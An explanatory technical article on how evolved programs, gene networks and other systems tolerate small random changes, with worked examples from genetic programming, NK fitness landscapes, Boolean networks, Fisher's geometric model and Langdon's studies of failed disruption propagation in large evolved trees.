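# How large evolved programs respond to small mutations, and what this implies for human-level cognition

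## What mutation and robustness mean for an evolved program

Mutational robustness is the extent to which a system keeps behaving as before when its heritable description, such as a genome or a program's code, changes at random. Biologists developed the idea for living things, and computer scientists have since applied it to programs, both human-written and evolved. The question is whether a random change to one small part of a very large program, or of a brain, alters the output a little or breaks the whole system.

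Experience with software suggests that a small mutation would break a program, since one wrong character is often enough to stop a program from running at all. A missing symbol contributed to the loss of Mariner 1, a spacecraft bound for Venus. According to NASA, its rocket veered off course on 22 July 1962, and the Range Safety Officer sent the destruct command 294.5 seconds after lift-off. An antenna on the booster had lost its lock on the ground, a known problem that usually corrected itself. But someone had also left out the bar over a letter R in an equation, so by NASA's account the program did not respond to the lost signal as planned.

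Experience with organisms suggests the opposite, since no genome is copied perfectly and most creatures grow and breed with new mutations. Even Mariner 1 is a less clear case of brittleness than it looks, because the missing bar did damage only after the antenna had failed. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) note that people tend to think of software as brittle, and they apply biologists' terms to code to test whether it is.

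### One small program, two mutations

An organism's genotype is the information that specifies it, and its phenotype is its form and behaviour. For a program, the genotype is the code and the phenotype is what the code does when it runs. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, point out that evolved code, like DNA, has two roles, since the search edits it as data and the computer executes it as a program.

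Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that evolves programs, usually stored as trees. The tree for `x*x + x` has five nodes, with a plus sign at the root. The left branch is a multiplication sign with two leaves, both x, and the right branch is a single leaf, also x. Suppose the goal is a program that computes x² + x, tested on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, for which the correct outputs are 0, 2, 6 and 12. The search uses a fitness score to decide which programs to copy. Here, fitness can be the total error over the four tests, with zero the best possible score.

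A mutation is a random change to the tree. Let the first one replace the right-hand leaf with the small subtree `x*1`. The program is now `x*x + x*1`, which is two nodes longer and gives the same output for every input. This mutation is neutral. (Evolved programs tend to collect such passengers, and GP researchers call growth in size without a matching gain in fitness "bloat".)

A different mutation of the original tree turns the multiplication sign into a plus sign. The program becomes `(x+x) + x`, or 3x, and returns 0, 3, 6 and 9. It still passes two of the tests, but its total error rises from 0 to 4. This mutation is harmful, and a search that selects for low error will tend to drop the program.

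Crossover, the other common source of variation, makes a child from two parents, typically by replacing a subtree of one with a subtree of the other. If the second parent is `x + 1`, and all of it replaces the right-hand leaf of the first, the child is `x*x + (x+1)`.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary search puts these pieces into a short cycle:

1. Create a population of random candidates.
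2. Run each candidate on the tests and compute its fitness.
3. Pick parents by a method that favours the fitter candidates. A common one draws a few at random and takes the best of them.
4. Make children from the parents by crossover, mutation or plain copying.
5. Put the children in place of some or all of the old population, and return to step 2 until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

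Mutation changes the code, but selection depends only on the score, so a neutral mutation gets through step 3 as easily as no mutation at all. McDermott and O'Reilly trace this scheme of mutation and selection to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a search for a machine that could learn. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

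Different families of methods apply this cycle to different kinds of candidates. A classic genetic algorithm works on fixed-length strings, often strings of bits, in which a mutation flips a bit. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) describes GP as a specialised genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs or functions, so a mutation changes part of a program and candidates can grow or shrink. An evolution strategy works on a vector of real numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and relies more on mutation and selection than on crossover. In step 5, according to *Resolving the Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025), genetic algorithms typically replace the entire population in each generation, whereas GP and evolution strategies often keep their best candidates or replace only a few at a time.

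One common kind of evolution strategy adds random noise to its vector many times over, scores each noisy copy, and then moves the vector towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta + \frac{a}{n s} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \, \varepsilon_i$$

Here θ is the vector, each ε is a random noise vector, s is the size of the noise, F is the fitness of the noisy copy, n is the number of copies and a sets the length of the step. These updates approximate the gradient, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Robustness to "a small random change" means different things in evolution strategies and GP. A mutation in an evolution strategy typically changes every number slightly, whereas GP replaces one piece of the program with an entirely different one.

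### Robustness as a fraction

Call a genotype g, and call every genotype that a single mutation can make from it a neighbour. The mutational robustness of g, written R(g), is the fraction of its neighbours whose measured behaviour is unchanged. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, write it for fitness data as

$$R(g) = \frac{|\{g' \in N(g) : |f(g') - f(g)| < \sigma\}|}{|N(g)|}$$

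where N(g) is the set of neighbours, f is fitness and σ is a tolerance, which experimenters often set from the scatter between repeated measurements. Schulte and colleagues define a version for software, MutRB(P, T, M). It is the fraction of mutants of a program P, made with a set of mutation operators M, that both compile and pass a test suite T. Their notation has the merit of keeping the choices in view: nobody can state the robustness of a program without saying which mutations and which tests. A large program has far too many neighbours to list, so in practice experimenters estimate R from a random sample.

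Suppose a mutation swaps one node in the five-node tree for another of the same kind, with +, − and * as the available operations and x and 1 as the available leaves. The tree then has seven neighbours, few enough to list in full.

| Change to `x*x + x` | Result | Output at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| root + becomes − | x² − x | 0, 0, 2, 6 | 12 |
| root + becomes * | x³ | 0, 1, 8, 27 | 18 |
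| * becomes + | 3x | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 4 |
| * becomes − | x | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 14 |
| first leaf becomes 1 | 2x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| second leaf becomes 1 | 2x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| third leaf becomes 1 | x² + 1 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 4 |

Every neighbour fails at least one test, so R = 0. If we test only the inputs 0 and 2, the neighbour 3x passes and R = 1/7. If we test only the input 0, six of the seven neighbours pass and R = 6/7. R rises only because the tests are weaker, since the program has not changed.

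R also depends on the tolerance. With all four tests restored, R is 2/7 if a total error below 5 counts as "unchanged", and 4/7 if the limit is 10. For neural networks, R depends almost entirely on this choice, because almost any change to a weight that is in use alters some output at least slightly. A network also has infinitely many neighbours, so its R has to be the probability that a random perturbation of a stated size keeps the error within a stated tolerance.

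The mutation operator matters just as much. Suppose a mutation instead replaces one leaf with any three-node subtree made from the same symbols. The tree now has 36 neighbours, and six of them are neutral on all four tests, because `x*1` and `1*x` can each replace any of the three leaves without affecting the test results. This raises R from 0 to 1/6. Some forms of GP use what McDermott and O'Reilly call an indirect representation, in which mutation alters an array of integers and a fixed procedure then turns the array into a program. Changing one integer may change much of the program or none of it, depending on the procedure.

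A mutant can also pass the tests without being the same program as the original. Schulte and colleagues give the example of quicksort, which sorts a list by splitting it and then calling itself on the left part and on the right part. Swapping those two calls changes the order of the work but not the sorted list, so the mutant is still correct. The mutant 3x is wrong but passes when tested only at 0 and 2. Both mutants count as neutral in R.

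R depends on how a program is written as well as on its behaviour. The program `x*x + x + (x-x)*x` gives the same outputs as `x*x + x`, but under node swaps it has sixteen neighbours, two of which are neutral on the four tests. Its last term is always zero, so the plus sign before that term can become a minus, and the final x can become 1. R is 1/8 for this program and 0 for the shorter one. For this reason, *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness* (2015) distinguishes the robustness of a single genotype from that of a phenotype, which is the average over all the genotypes that produce it. The paper also gives a baseline for comparison. If phenotypes were distributed at random over genotypes, a phenotype's expected robustness would equal its share of all genotypes. A higher figure means that genotypes with the same behaviour are close together. When single mutations link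 them into a connected set, biologists call that set a neutral network (which is unrelated to neural networks).

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that complex systems tolerate random change may mean any of four things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The simplest claim is that most changes have no effect, meaning that R exceeds one half. Whether this is true depends on the tests, tolerance and operators used, as described above.

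High robustness, R, does not guarantee that the average effect of a mutation is small. If 99 mutants in 100 behave exactly as before and the hundredth crashes and loses 1,000 points of fitness, R is 0.99, but the average loss is still 10 points. R can also be low when the average effect is tiny. If every random nudge to a network's weights shifts its output by a thousandth, R is 0 when no change in output is tolerated.

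A further claim is that the effect of a change shrinks as the system grows. Testing this requires comparing systems of different sizes, so no measurement on a single program can establish it. The claim is also ambiguous unless it specifies how many mutations the larger system receives. A million-line program could receive one mutation in total, or one per thousand lines, which would be a thousand mutations and a much larger disruption. If each mutation were neutral with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, ten mutations would leave behaviour intact about 35% of the time, and a hundred would do so about three times in 100,000. Mutations are often not independent, however, because the effect of one can depend on which others are present, which geneticists call epistasis.

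The most important claim for anyone who wants to evolve something is that useful changes are easy to find. Robustness does not guarantee this capacity to produce useful heritable variants, called evolvability, because a program with robustness R = 1 has no neighbour that behaves measurably differently, for better or worse.

The small tree shows how loosely the two are connected. If the goal becomes x² + x + 1, `x*x + x` is off by 1 on each of the four tests, for a total error of 4. All seven node swaps increase the error, so a search that used only those swaps and accepted only improvements would be stuck. Of the 36 neighbours made by replacing a leaf with a three-node subtree, 2 have a lower error, and both match the target exactly by putting `x+1` or `1+x` at the right-hand leaf. A neutral mutation can also help the search reach the target. Replacing the last `x` with `x*1` doesn't change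 the program's behaviour, but a single node swap can then turn the second multiplication sign into a plus, giving the target `x*x + (x+1)`.

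## How the effect of one change depends on size and wiring

Most mutations affect a program with five nodes because it has hardly any parts to spare. Each part of a program with a million nodes may matter much less, depending on how the parts combine.

In the simplest favourable case, the output is the average of N independent parts, each contributing a number between 0 and 1. Changing one part moves its contribution by at most 1, so the output moves by at most 1/N. If the contributions are drawn uniformly at random and a mutation replaces one of them with a new draw, the typical (root-mean-square) change in the output is 0.41/N, which is 0.004 for a hundred parts and 0.0000004 for a million.

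This result comes from the averaging as much as from the size. If one part carries half the weight, changing it can move the output by up to a half, however many other parts there are. If the output requires every part to work, one broken part is enough to ruin it, and adding parts only creates more ways to fail.

### The NK model

Parts of real systems also affect each other. The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model in the 1980s to vary the amount of interaction separately from the size. A genotype in this model is a string of N sites, each 0 or 1. Campos, Adami and Wilke, in *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes*, define its fitness as an average of N contributions, one per site:

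$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

Each contribution depends on the state of its own site and the states of K other sites. The modeller draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of those K+1 states and records it in a fixed table. With K = 2, each site has a table of eight numbers.

A mutation flips one site. This moves the site's own contribution to a different entry in its table, and it does the same to every other contribution that depends on the site. On average there are K of those, so one mutation redraws K+1 contributions. Each of them changes by the difference between two independent uniform numbers, which has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The variances add up, and the fitness formula divides the total change by N, so

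$$\text{typical change} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{K+1}{6}}$$

Whether such a change is large depends on how much fitness varies. The standard deviation of fitness among random genotypes is 1/√(12N), or about 0.029 when N = 100. The table compares the change with this standard deviation.

| N | K | Typical change from one mutation | Spread among random genotypes | Change ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
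| 100 | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.0029 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.00013 | 0.0029 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 0.0041 | 0.0029 | 1.41 |

With K = 0, the parts are independent and the model reduces to the plain average. With N = 100 and K = 99, every mutation redraws all hundred contributions. The typical change is then 0.041, which equals the typical difference between two genotypes picked at random (√2 times the spread). One mutation therefore has the same effect as replacing the whole genotype with a random one. This is also true of larger systems. At N = 10,000 and K = 9,999, the typical change is smaller, but the spread is smaller by the same factor.

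How much a mutation's relative effect shrinks as a system grows depends on whether K grows with N. If each site keeps nine partners while the system grows from 100 sites to 10,000, the relative effect falls tenfold, but it hardly falls at all if each site's partners remain a fixed fraction of the whole. The total effect also doesn't shrink if the number of mutations grows in proportion to N. Even with K = 0, one mutation per thousand sites moves a system by about 4.5% of the spread, whatever its size.

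*Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2013) shows that the correlation between the fitness of a genotype and that of its one-mutation neighbours is 1 − (K+1)/N, whether a site's partners are adjacent sites, random sites or members of a closed block. The choice of partners does affect the number of local peaks.

With a tolerance of zero, mutational robustness, R, reflects none of this, because it is 0 at both K = 0 and K = 99. With a tolerance of 0.01 and N = 100, R is 1 at K = 0 and about 0.19 at K = 99.

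Several mutations at once can erase the fitness gained through selection, even at moderate K. When N = 32 and K = 8, three mutations reduce the correlation between a genotype's new and original fitness to 0.36. Campos and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 genotypes with these values. Mean fitness was highest when each site mutated with a probability of about 0.001 per copy. At a probability of 0.1, or about three mutations per copy, mean fitness fell to 0.5, the average for a random genotype.

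Search can be hard even when each mutation has a small effect. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews results for NK landscapes in which K stays constant while the number of sites grows. The chance that a path of steadily rising fitness connects two distant genotypes tends to zero. Such paths are more likely in fully random landscapes, where high peaks can often be reached from far away. Paths are rarer at low K because a small group of interacting sites can block every long path, for example when two mutations are harmful separately but helpful together, whatever the state of the other sites.

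Srivastava and colleagues also describe measurements on real genes. In one experiment, biologists built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance. The five mutations can accumulate in 120 different orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. If each mutation had been helpful regardless of the others, resistance would have risen at every step in all 120. Other small landscapes also fall between the independent and the fully random extremes. But each covers only a handful of mutations, often in a single gene, so they are weak evidence about the value of K for a whole genome.

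### Damage spreading in Boolean networks

The NK model counts only the contributions that a mutation affects directly. In a running program or a living cell, changing one value can change others, which can then change still more. According to *Analysis of random Boolean networks using the average sensitivity* (2007), Kauffman began to study this process in 1969, using random networks of on/off nodes as simple models of gene regulation.

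Each node takes input from K others and has a rule, a table that gives its next state for every combination of inputs. Each entry in the table is "on" with probability p. Now flip one node and leave the rest alone. The K or so nodes that depend on it will each look up a different entry in their tables, and two random entries differ with probability 2p(1−p). The expected number of changed nodes at the next step is the average sensitivity:

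$$s = 2p(1-p)K$$

The change tends to die out if s is below 1 and to spread if s is above 1. When "on" and "off" are equally likely, s = K/2, so the boundary is at two inputs per node. After ten steps, the expected number of changed nodes is about 0.001 with K = 1 and about 58 with K = 3, as long as the network is large enough for the changes not to overlap. Lopsided rules raise the boundary because most of their entries are the same. With p = 0.9, it is 5.6 inputs per node.

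Larger networks are better protected against a single flip only on the ordered side of this boundary. *Damage Spreading in Spatial and Small-world Random Boolean Networks* (2009) reports that at about 1.875 inputs per node, one flip eventually changes the same number of nodes whatever the network's size, so the fraction changed falls towards zero as networks grow. At high connectivity, the number changed is proportional to the network's size, so one flip disturbs the same share of a large network as of a small one.

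When s is above 1, chance also affects whether a change spreads. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis*, simulated a genotype of 4,096 bits feeding 16 layers of nodes, where each node took a majority vote of three inputs from the layer below. For these nodes s is 1.5, yet over 40% of single mutations never reached the top layer. A simple branching process with the same average dies out about 42% of the time, because a change may happen to hit few nodes in the first layers, or none that respond.

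The type of rule can matter more than the number of inputs. The table below compares four rules with three inputs each. For each input, it gives the chance that flipping that input changes the output, assuming all input combinations are equally likely. The sum of a rule's three chances is the value of s for a network that uses only that rule.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum (s) |
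|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three on | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| first on, or both others on | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| at least two on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| an odd number on (parity) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the first two rules, a single input can settle the output regardless of the others. Biologists call such rules canalizing. Parity is at the other extreme, because its output changes whenever any one input flips, however many inputs there are. Kadelka (2025), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, reports that expert-built models of gene networks consist almost entirely of canalizing rules, even though such rules are rare among all possible rules with many inputs. He also cautions that some researchers assume canalizing rules when they build their models.

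*Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks* (Daniels, Kim and colleagues, 2018) measured s in 66 of these models, with between 5 and 321 nodes, and found values close to 1. In random networks with the same number of connections and the same average p, a change was much more likely to spread. The real networks had more canalizing rules, and their genes with many inputs tended to have more lopsided rules.

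Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, argue that a value near 1 makes the cell look less stable than it is. Most of the 72 models they studied include nodes that represent outside conditions, such as the presence of a nutrient. These nodes keep whatever state they have, so flipping one changes the environment permanently. Flipping only the other nodes is a more relevant test of internal damage. When Park and colleagues did this, s typically fell below 1 and most disturbances were temporary. In one model of gut bacteria, s fell from about 1 to 0.39. There were exceptions, such as a plant cell-cycle model with nearly five inputs per node, where s was above 1.2.

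All these tests flip a state once, whereas a mutation changes a rule permanently. The mutated rule produces a wrong value each time the altered entry comes up, and s determines whether that value fades or spreads. A low s limits how far the damage reaches, but the rule still produces wrong values.

### Fisher's geometric model

How often a mutation helps is a separate question from how large its effect is. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher compared an organism to a microscope with many knobs. The more knobs there are, the less likely it is that turning them at random will sharpen the image.

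In his model, an organism is a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait. Fitness falls with the distance d from an optimum. A mutation moves the point by a fixed distance m in a random direction, and it helps if the point ends up closer to the optimum. If c is the cosine of the angle between the mutation and the direction of the optimum, the new squared distance is d² + m² − 2dmc, so the mutation helps when c is greater than m/2d. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one. The value of c is then roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which gives

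$$P(\text{helps}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m\sqrt{n}}{2d}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is a fifth of d, the chance is about 31% with 25 traits, 16% with 100 and 2.3% with 400. With 2,500 traits it is about three in ten million. Tiny mutations still help almost half the time, but to keep the chance at 16% while n rises from 100 to 400, the size of the mutation has to halve.

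However, the average harm does not grow with the number of traits, n. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a version of the model in which fitness is minus half the squared distance from the optimum. In that version, a mutation of size m lowers fitness by m²/2 on average, whatever the value of n. Adding traits only narrows the spread around this average, so beneficial mutations become rarer.

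Fisher assumed that every mutation affects every trait. Suppose instead that a mutation affects only k traits, shifting each by about a, and that each trait is off its optimum by b. The chance that the mutation helps is then 1 − Φ(a√k/2b), which doesn't depend on the total number of traits. If a is a fifth of b, a mutation that affects 25 traits out of 2,500 helps 31% of the time, and one that affects all 2,500 almost never does. As in the NK model, the chance that a change helps depends on how many things it affects.

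*Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (Yıldırım and James, 2026) compares these two ideas of complexity by inferring the effects of mutations from genetic variation in yeast, fruit flies and mice. The share of beneficial mutations did not fall steadily from yeast to mouse, as it should if it depended mainly on the complexity of the whole organism. Within each genome, the share tended to be lower in genes under stronger selective constraint, which are also more active and have more connections to other genes. This fits the version with k, but the evidence is indirect. Selection also keeps those genes closer to their optimum, which would leave less room for improvement even if connections had no effect.

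### Hash functions

Some intricate systems amplify small changes by design. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which people use, for example, to check that nobody has altered a file. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. Flipping one bit of the input changes about half of them, usually between 112 and 144, whether the input is a short password or a file of several gigabytes. The function does this by mixing its internal state over 64 rounds, with operations that include parity, so that each round spreads any difference further.

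Flipping a bit of the input leaves the code intact, however, and mutations to the code have more varied effects. Some, such as a change to an error message or a swap of the two terms in an addition, never alter a computed value, so the hash stays correct. A wrong constant in an early round does as much damage as a flipped input bit, because the later rounds spread the error. The error cannot die out on the way, because each round is reversible for a given input, so two different internal states can never become the same. If the wrong constant is in the last round and the input fits in a single block, at most 64 of the hash's 256 bits can change.

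A hash program can therefore have an R well above zero if many possible mutations fall on code that does not affect the result. But few of the mutations that do affect the result have a small effect, which would make such a program very hard to evolve. A version with one early mistake matches the correct output on about half the bits, no better than random guessing, so selection cannot favor it over a random program. Most programs are less extreme because many of their steps discard information, which can remove an error before it reaches the output.

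### When growth makes a system more tolerant

Weak coupling is the most general condition that makes effects shrink. It requires that each part influence only a limited number of others, even as the system grows, and that disturbances fade faster than they spread.

Redundancy hides a change completely until a second one occurs. If a program takes a majority vote among three copies of a component, and each copy fails independently with probability 0.01, the majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000. The vote fails if all three copies have the same mutation or if the part that counts the votes is faulty. Extra code that does a different job makes a program larger but not more redundant.

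Averaging over more inputs makes a node less sensitive to each one, but a single change can still affect more of the network if each node also feeds more others. *Criticality in Random Threshold Networks* examines nodes that switch on when the sum of their inputs passes a threshold, much like simplified neurons. A single input decides the outcome only when the others are almost tied, which becomes rarer as the number of inputs, k, increases. For a majority vote among 101 inputs, the chance is about 8%. But in a network where every node has 101 inputs, every node also feeds about 101 others, so one flip changes about eight nodes at the next step. Total damage grows roughly with √k. Large neural networks also combine many inputs per unit with many outputs, so only measurements can show which effect is larger.

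If a program grows from a thousand lines to a million by adding functions that few others use, a typical mutation affects a shrinking share of what the program does. But if all the new code reads and writes the same data, K (the number of other parts each part interacts with) grows along with N (the number of parts), and the larger program may be no safer from a single mutation than the smaller one.

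## How a change is lost before it reaches a program's output

The operations in a program discard information, and the effect of a change can be lost with it. *Dissipative Polynomials* (Langdon, Petke and Clark, 2021) uses this to explain why large programs tolerate so many changes. Langdon, who has also tested the idea on evolved programs, calls the effect failed disruption propagation (FDP).

Even a single addition can lose information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so you can't tell from the 8 alone which pair was added. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits of information and gives back at most 32. In a program stored as a tree, a value deep inside has to pass through every operation between it and the root, which gives the output. If each operation passes a change on with probability 0.8, the change survives ten operations about 11% of the time and fifty operations about once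 in 70,000.

In a tree of pure arithmetic, this loss is also permanent. Once an operation gives the same result with and without the change, every operation above it does too, because nothing else carries the difference upwards. The number of tests a change affects can therefore fall on the way to the root but never rise.

Turning 3 + 5 into 2 + 6 preserves the sum because two changes cancel. In a tree, a change at one node reaches each operation above it through only one input, and changing one input of an exact addition always changes the sum, as when 3 + 5 becomes 4 + 5. Exact addition therefore never stops a single change, even though it loses information, so other operations must stop it.

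### Execution, infection and propagation

Software testers divide the path from a fault to a visible failure into stages. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, trace the scheme to the software engineer Jeffrey Voas. The faulty code must run (execution), it must alter a value (infection), and the altered value must affect the output (propagation). The chance that a fault shows is the product of the three:

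$$P(\text{visible}) = P(\text{runs}) \times P(\text{alters a value} \mid \text{runs}) \times P(\text{reaches output} \mid \text{altered})$$

Jahangirova and colleagues illustrate this with a short function. Its first line should add 2 to the input x, but a fault makes it multiply x by 3 instead. If the result is positive, the function returns its remainder after division by 4.

| Input | Value after first line, correct | Value after first line, faulty | Output, correct | Output, faulty |
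|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 | 3 | 3 |

The faulty line runs every time. With an input of 1 it computes the right value, so there is no infection. With an input of 5 it computes 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the error disappears. The same happens for every odd input above 1, but every positive even input gives a wrong answer.

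A mutation can be neutral because it fails at any of these stages, and only a failure at the last one is FDP. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) reports a small example, with ten mutants run on twelve tests. Five mutants changed an observable output. Two others altered the program's internal state without changing any output. The remaining three ran but altered nothing. One of these three made a comparison of session names case-insensitive, and no test used two names that differed only in case. FDP therefore explains two of the five mutants that the tests missed.

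### The Fibonacci experiment

Langdon (2022) measured propagation on its own in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, using programs evolved to produce the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The problem comes from John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming. The programs could use the numbers 0 to 3, the position J in the sequence (counting from 0), addition, subtraction, multiplication and a function named SRF.

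SRF looks up the program's own answer to an earlier test. Its first input is the number of that test. Its second is a default value, which SRF returns if the first input does not point to an earlier test. With this function, eleven nodes are enough to solve the problem:

`SRF(J−1, 1) + SRF(J−2, 0)`

Langdon produced much larger solutions. He evolved a population of 50,000 trees for 1,000 generations, made every child by crossover, and set no limit on size or depth. Fitness was the total error over the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. He did ten runs and kept one tree from each. The ten trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes each and 487,186 in total, and five of them got all 20 numbers right.

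He then disturbed every node of every tree on each of the 20 tests, for a total of 9,743,720 disturbances, and checked whether the output changed. He added 1 to the node's value in one version of the experiment and replaced the value with a random 32-bit integer in the other. About 99.7% of outputs stayed the same in both versions. In six of the ten trees, the share of nodes that affected any test was identical in the two versions to three decimal places.

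These disturbances change values while the program runs but do not change its code. The system evaluates every node, and adding 1 always changes a value, so execution and infection are certain. A real mutation can also fail to be executed or to change a value, so the trees could be even more tolerant of mutations than of these disturbances. But for the few nodes that do matter, the experiment may understate the damage, because SRF always looked up answers from the undisturbed program. After a real mutation, it could also look up wrong answers.

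Langdon also measured how far each disturbance travelled before it disappeared. The share still present fell roughly exponentially with the number of levels, d, at rates between exp(−d/3) and exp(−d/5) depending on the tree. At the faster rate each level passes on about 72% of the disturbances that reach it, and at the slower rate about 82%. The depth at which only one in a hundred remains follows from

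$$e^{-d/k} = \frac{1}{100} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = k \ln 100 \approx 4.6k$$

This gives 14 levels for k = 3 and 23 levels for k = 5. The trees were 33 to 663 levels deep, so most of their nodes were much further from the output than that.

These rates are medians. In most trees, over 99% of the disturbances that changed the output began within 8 levels of the root, but in three trees, more than 1% began over 20 levels down. None began more than 31 levels down.

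The evolutionary runs give some evidence about real changes to code. Langdon's system scored a child by comparing it with its parent, and it stopped recalculating wherever their values agreed again. By generation 1,000 it had to evaluate only 2.9% of the operations in the population, though some of this saving came from the trees being similar to one another. *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (2022) describes how this shortcut and parallel hardware let a 16-core computer do the equivalent of up to 1.1 trillion operations per second while skipping most of them.

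### What stopped the disturbances

Langdon looked for the cause in the cases where a disturbance stopped at the same node on all 20 tests. In 20% of them, that node was a multiplication by zero, which gives zero whatever the other input is. In the rest, it was SRF, nearly always because the function returned its default value both before and after the disturbance. None stopped at an addition or subtraction.

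This also explains why a huge disturbance did no more damage than a tiny one. Suppose the first input to SRF is −50, which does not point to any test. Adding 1 makes it −49, which doesn't either. A random 32-bit integer has less than one chance in 200 million of pointing to an earlier test, since there are at most 19. In all these cases SRF returns its default. Similarly, multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the size of the other input.

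So the decay rate of exp(−d/3) to exp(−d/5) is specific to one set of operations and the trees that evolution built from them. Koza included SRF to let programs refer back to their earlier answers. Most programming languages have nothing quite like it, but many of their constructs work in a similar way, such as an "if" statement that takes the same branch for a wide range of values. How quickly a program loses a disturbance would depend on how often it uses such constructs and how often their inputs fall well inside the range.

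### Whether the larger trees are sturdier

In the 771-node tree, 7.5% of the nodes changed the output on at least one test when Langdon added 1 to their values. In a tree with 53,305 nodes, only 0.032% did. The table gives these shares for all ten trees, with the number of nodes each implies.

| Nodes | Depth | Total error on 20 tests | Share of nodes that mattered | Number of nodes that mattered |
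|---|---|---|---|---|
| 771 | 33 | 0 | 7.523% | 58 |
| 4,347 | 160 | 10 | 1.449% | 63 |
| 23,289 | 220 | 184 | 3.010% | 701 |
| 23,377 | 360 | 0 | 0.137% | 32 |
| 35,727 | 425 | 0 | 0.073% | 26 |
| 51,697 | 626 | 0 | 0.056% | 29 |
| 53,305 | 485 | 0 | 0.032% | 17 |
| 77,479 | 454 | 632 | 0.253% | 196 |
| 86,035 | 663 | 20 | 0.114% | 98 |
| 131,159 | 449 | 130 | 0.127% | 167 |

One random disturbance is about 235 times less likely to matter in the 53,305-node tree than in the 771-node tree. Most of that difference is because the larger tree has 69 times as many nodes. The rest is because fewer of its nodes matter, about 17 against 58, a factor of 3.4. If disturbances hit one node in every thousand instead of one node per tree, the larger tree's advantage would be only this factor of 3.4.

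Greater size does not reliably bring even the smaller factor. Two of the trees have almost the same number of nodes, 23,289 and 23,377, but 701 nodes matter in the first and 32 in the second. The five trees with perfect scores all have fewer nodes that matter than the five with errors, but ten trees are too few to establish why.

Adding 1 to any of the eleven values in the eleven-node solution makes at least one of its 20 answers wrong. The 53,305-node tree gives the same 20 answers, but only about 17 of its nodes matter, so it amounts to a program roughly the size of the eleven-node solution with more than 53,000 other nodes attached. Nearly all of its tolerance comes from code far from the output, and the few nodes that matter are still easy to break.

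All ten trees compute the same short sequence, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a program grows because it does more. In a program with a thousand separate outputs, each with its own few layers of code, much of the code would be close to an output, so a random change would be more likely to have a visible effect, though perhaps on only one output.

Code that tolerates damage is also hard for evolution to improve. Langdon estimates that beyond five to seven levels of nesting, most single mutations and crossovers have no measurable effect, which leaves selection little to act on. He suggests that failed disruption propagation (FDP) may cause evolution to stall, and that large evolved programs should be built from many shallow modules. In *Dissipative Arithmetic* (2022), he also proposes crossover and mutation operators that take depth into account.

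### Rounding in long polynomials

*Dissipative Polynomials* describes the same effect in programs that were randomly generated rather than evolved. Langdon and colleagues generated ten polynomials, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications and 12,501 leaves. About half the leaves were the input x, and the rest were constants between −1 and 1. In each polynomial they replaced one randomly chosen piece with another, then compared the old and new versions at 1,001 values of x.

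Nine of the ten changes began between 142 and 325 levels below the root and disappeared before reaching it. The tenth began only 47 levels down and altered the output for 26 of the 1,001 values, with a root-mean-square difference of 0.00000005. Since these polynomials were random, selection cannot have made them robust.

The change is lost here through rounding. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 0.000000001 to 0.8 gives exactly 0.8. If multiplications shrink a difference to that size, adding a larger number next will usually erase it.

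In one polynomial, the change replaced a single x with an expression of 67 nodes. At that point the old and new values typically differed by about 1. Two operations higher, a multiplication had cut the difference to about 0.0001. After nine operations the two versions agreed exactly at 205 of the 1,001 values of x, and after 113 operations they agreed at all of them.

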